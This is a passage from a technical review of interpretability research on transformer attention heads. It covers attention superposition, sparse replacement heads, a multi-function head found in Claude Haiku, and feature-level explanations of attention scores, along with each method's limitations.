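Matching a model's outputs also doesn't show which program the model runs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hard-coded six methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sort the list and two count the numbers, yet the models that use them are all at least 96 percent accurate. Huang and colleagues' programs have better support than a guess that happens to give the right outputs, because they start from the model's weights. But after pruning and simplification, the main check on these programs is the 90 percent match.

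### One function in several heads

A head in a language model can also be hard to explain because it doesn't correspond to a single function. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a model can split one function across several heads and put parts of several functions in the same head. The name comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If a head performs several functions at once, a single row of its attention weights may combine them all and look diffuse, even if each function involves only a few tokens.

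Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a head with several jobs in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. It does at least three unrelated things:

- It links the two parts of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776".
- It links the parts of a long word, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model work out how wide the line is.

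Even these descriptions are incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They also point out that a head can do several jobs without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each result in a different direction. Later layers can then distinguish the results using that head's output alone.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, try to separate the functions. They train a replacement for each attention layer that has about 6,000 heads instead of 12 in the small language model Pythia-160M, and about 32,000 instead of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

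Each new head reads a single number from every token and averages these numbers using softmax weights. It then multiplies a fixed direction by the average and adds the result to the current token's vector. Only the heads with the largest averages contribute to each token, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. Training makes their combined output as close as possible to the original layer's.

"Sparse" here refers to the number of active heads, not the number of tokens they attend to. A new head can still spread its weight over the whole text, but it is easier to explain because its output is a single number, the sum of one contribution from each token. Suppose a head attends equally to 100 tokens but reads zero from 97 of them. The three tokens that contribute to its output can be identified from the contributions but not from an attention map, where all 100 weights are equal.

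### Testing the replacement heads

He et al. had GPT-4o describe what each head responds to, then use the description to predict the head's behaviour on other text. They compared the results with those for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few features. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia, the new heads scored significantly better in six and significantly worse in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

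They also found versions of known heads, including induction heads, name movers and attention sinks. Other heads in Llama track a topic. In a text about a presidency, for example, many later tokens attend to earlier words related to the presidency.

The heads for arithmetic show how a function can be divided among several heads. For "36 + 62 =", three heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions, so together the heads identify a number that each describes only roughly. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way.

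To estimate how much superposition there is, He and colleagues counted how many of Pythia's original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of each new head's output. About half of the new heads need only one original head, a quarter need two, an eighth need three and an eighth need more. In the main text, they put the share spread over multiple heads at about 25 percent, which conflicts with this breakdown, though they may mean only those that need three or more. The result depends on the cut-off, since a new head that gets 85 percent of its output from one original head counts as spread over at least two.

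A behavior can be spread over several heads without being in superposition. One of the new heads handles induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two original heads. Both of those are induction heads, so they could simply be doing the same job.

The replacement is also approximate, and in one test it left about 11 percent of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. The new heads learn their own queries and keys, so an explanation of why a new head attends to a token may not apply to the original model. They perform slightly worse with the original queries and keys. Groups of 64 or 128 new heads also share queries and keys, so the heads aren't fully separate. Each replacement covers only one layer, so it can't find a function that is split between layers.

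Most of the new heads are also inactive, which wastes computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause. The outputs of an attention layer effectively use only about 60 percent of the available dimensions, so features that start in random directions often fit them poorly. In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, starting the features inside the space that the outputs use, together with a different optimiser, reduced inactive features from 87 percent to below 1 percent. Wang and colleagues report that the same starting method also helps with replacement models.

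### Whether attention superposition occurs in real models

Anthropic's researchers have published evidence for attention superposition in language models but have become more cautious about it. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that can each combine the attention patterns of several heads, then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same level of error, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, and more of them linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

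Features that can combine heads should have some advantage, because they can also use just one. The size of the difference is therefore better evidence than its direction. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that functions are spread over layers. Describing two layers together took about half as many active features as describing them separately. They present all of these results as preliminary.

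About a year later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example from a real language model. A convincing example would be a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together. The clearest demonstrations so far are toy models. One from 2024 puts five known functions into two heads, according to He and colleagues.

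Luger and colleagues also question whether a head with a single output direction is the right unit. An induction head can copy almost any word, so a method limited to single directions has to split it into many parts. The results of He and colleagues fit this criticism, since they list separate induction heads for "you", for "ve", for last names and for Italian.

### Explaining attention scores with features

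None of this fully explains why a head attends to some tokens more than others. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's logits in terms of features instead of tokens. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the vectors at the query and key positions as sums of features. Because a logit comes from a dot product, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

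logit = sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × link between them) + remainder

The head's query and key matrices determine how strongly two features are linked. Researchers can rank pairs of features by how much they contribute to the attention score. The rest of the score comes from biases and anything the features don't capture.

In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The heads that attend back to "Sally" appear to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3 to 10 percent of heads, and the model then predicted common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half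 as many heads, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

In another example, the task is to determine whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another does so if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from yes to no. As in the sorting program, the attention pattern itself carries information that the model uses.

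Features can also explain sharp attention that looks meaningless at the level of tokens. Luger and colleagues found a head that put 0.87 of its weight on the word "a" from the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied features related to Zambia to the position of "a". The later head seems to link places that fit the context with places that don't. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08.

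Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains each logit separately, not the competition between tokens in softmax. A pair of features that adds equally to every token's logit may top every token's list but has no effect on the attention weights. This is especially a problem for diffuse heads, where the differences between tokens are small and no single token's list explains the pattern. Researchers can compare the lists for all tokens, but they have to find the important differences by hand.

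When a head attends almost evenly, as the bracket counters do, studying its queries and keys may reveal little. Its values are then more informative, because they determine what the head averages.

Other heads spread their weight over a group of tokens with something in common. A filter head, for example, attends to all the items in a list that belong to a requested category. If the category is fruit, "fruit" explains the pattern much better than a list of the tokens. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the part of a head's queries and keys that represents such a property:

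1. They collect queries along with two sets of keys, one that matches the query on the property and one that doesn't, keeping everything else the same.
2. For each set, they average the products of the query and key entries, which gives a matrix.
3. They subtract one matrix from the other. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys represent the property, and how many there are.

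They first tested this on small single-head models that had to find the right item among 16 using two hidden properties. When they swapped the parts of the keys that represented both properties between two items, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. They then used the method to find interpretable directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and to measure how much of a logit these directions leave unexplained.

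This method can only test an idea the researcher already has about a head, because the researcher has to choose the property in advance. Also, when a head in the small models had too few dimensions to keep its two properties separate, it compressed both into the same directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct number of directions for each. Lee and colleagues leave open how often this happens in real language models.
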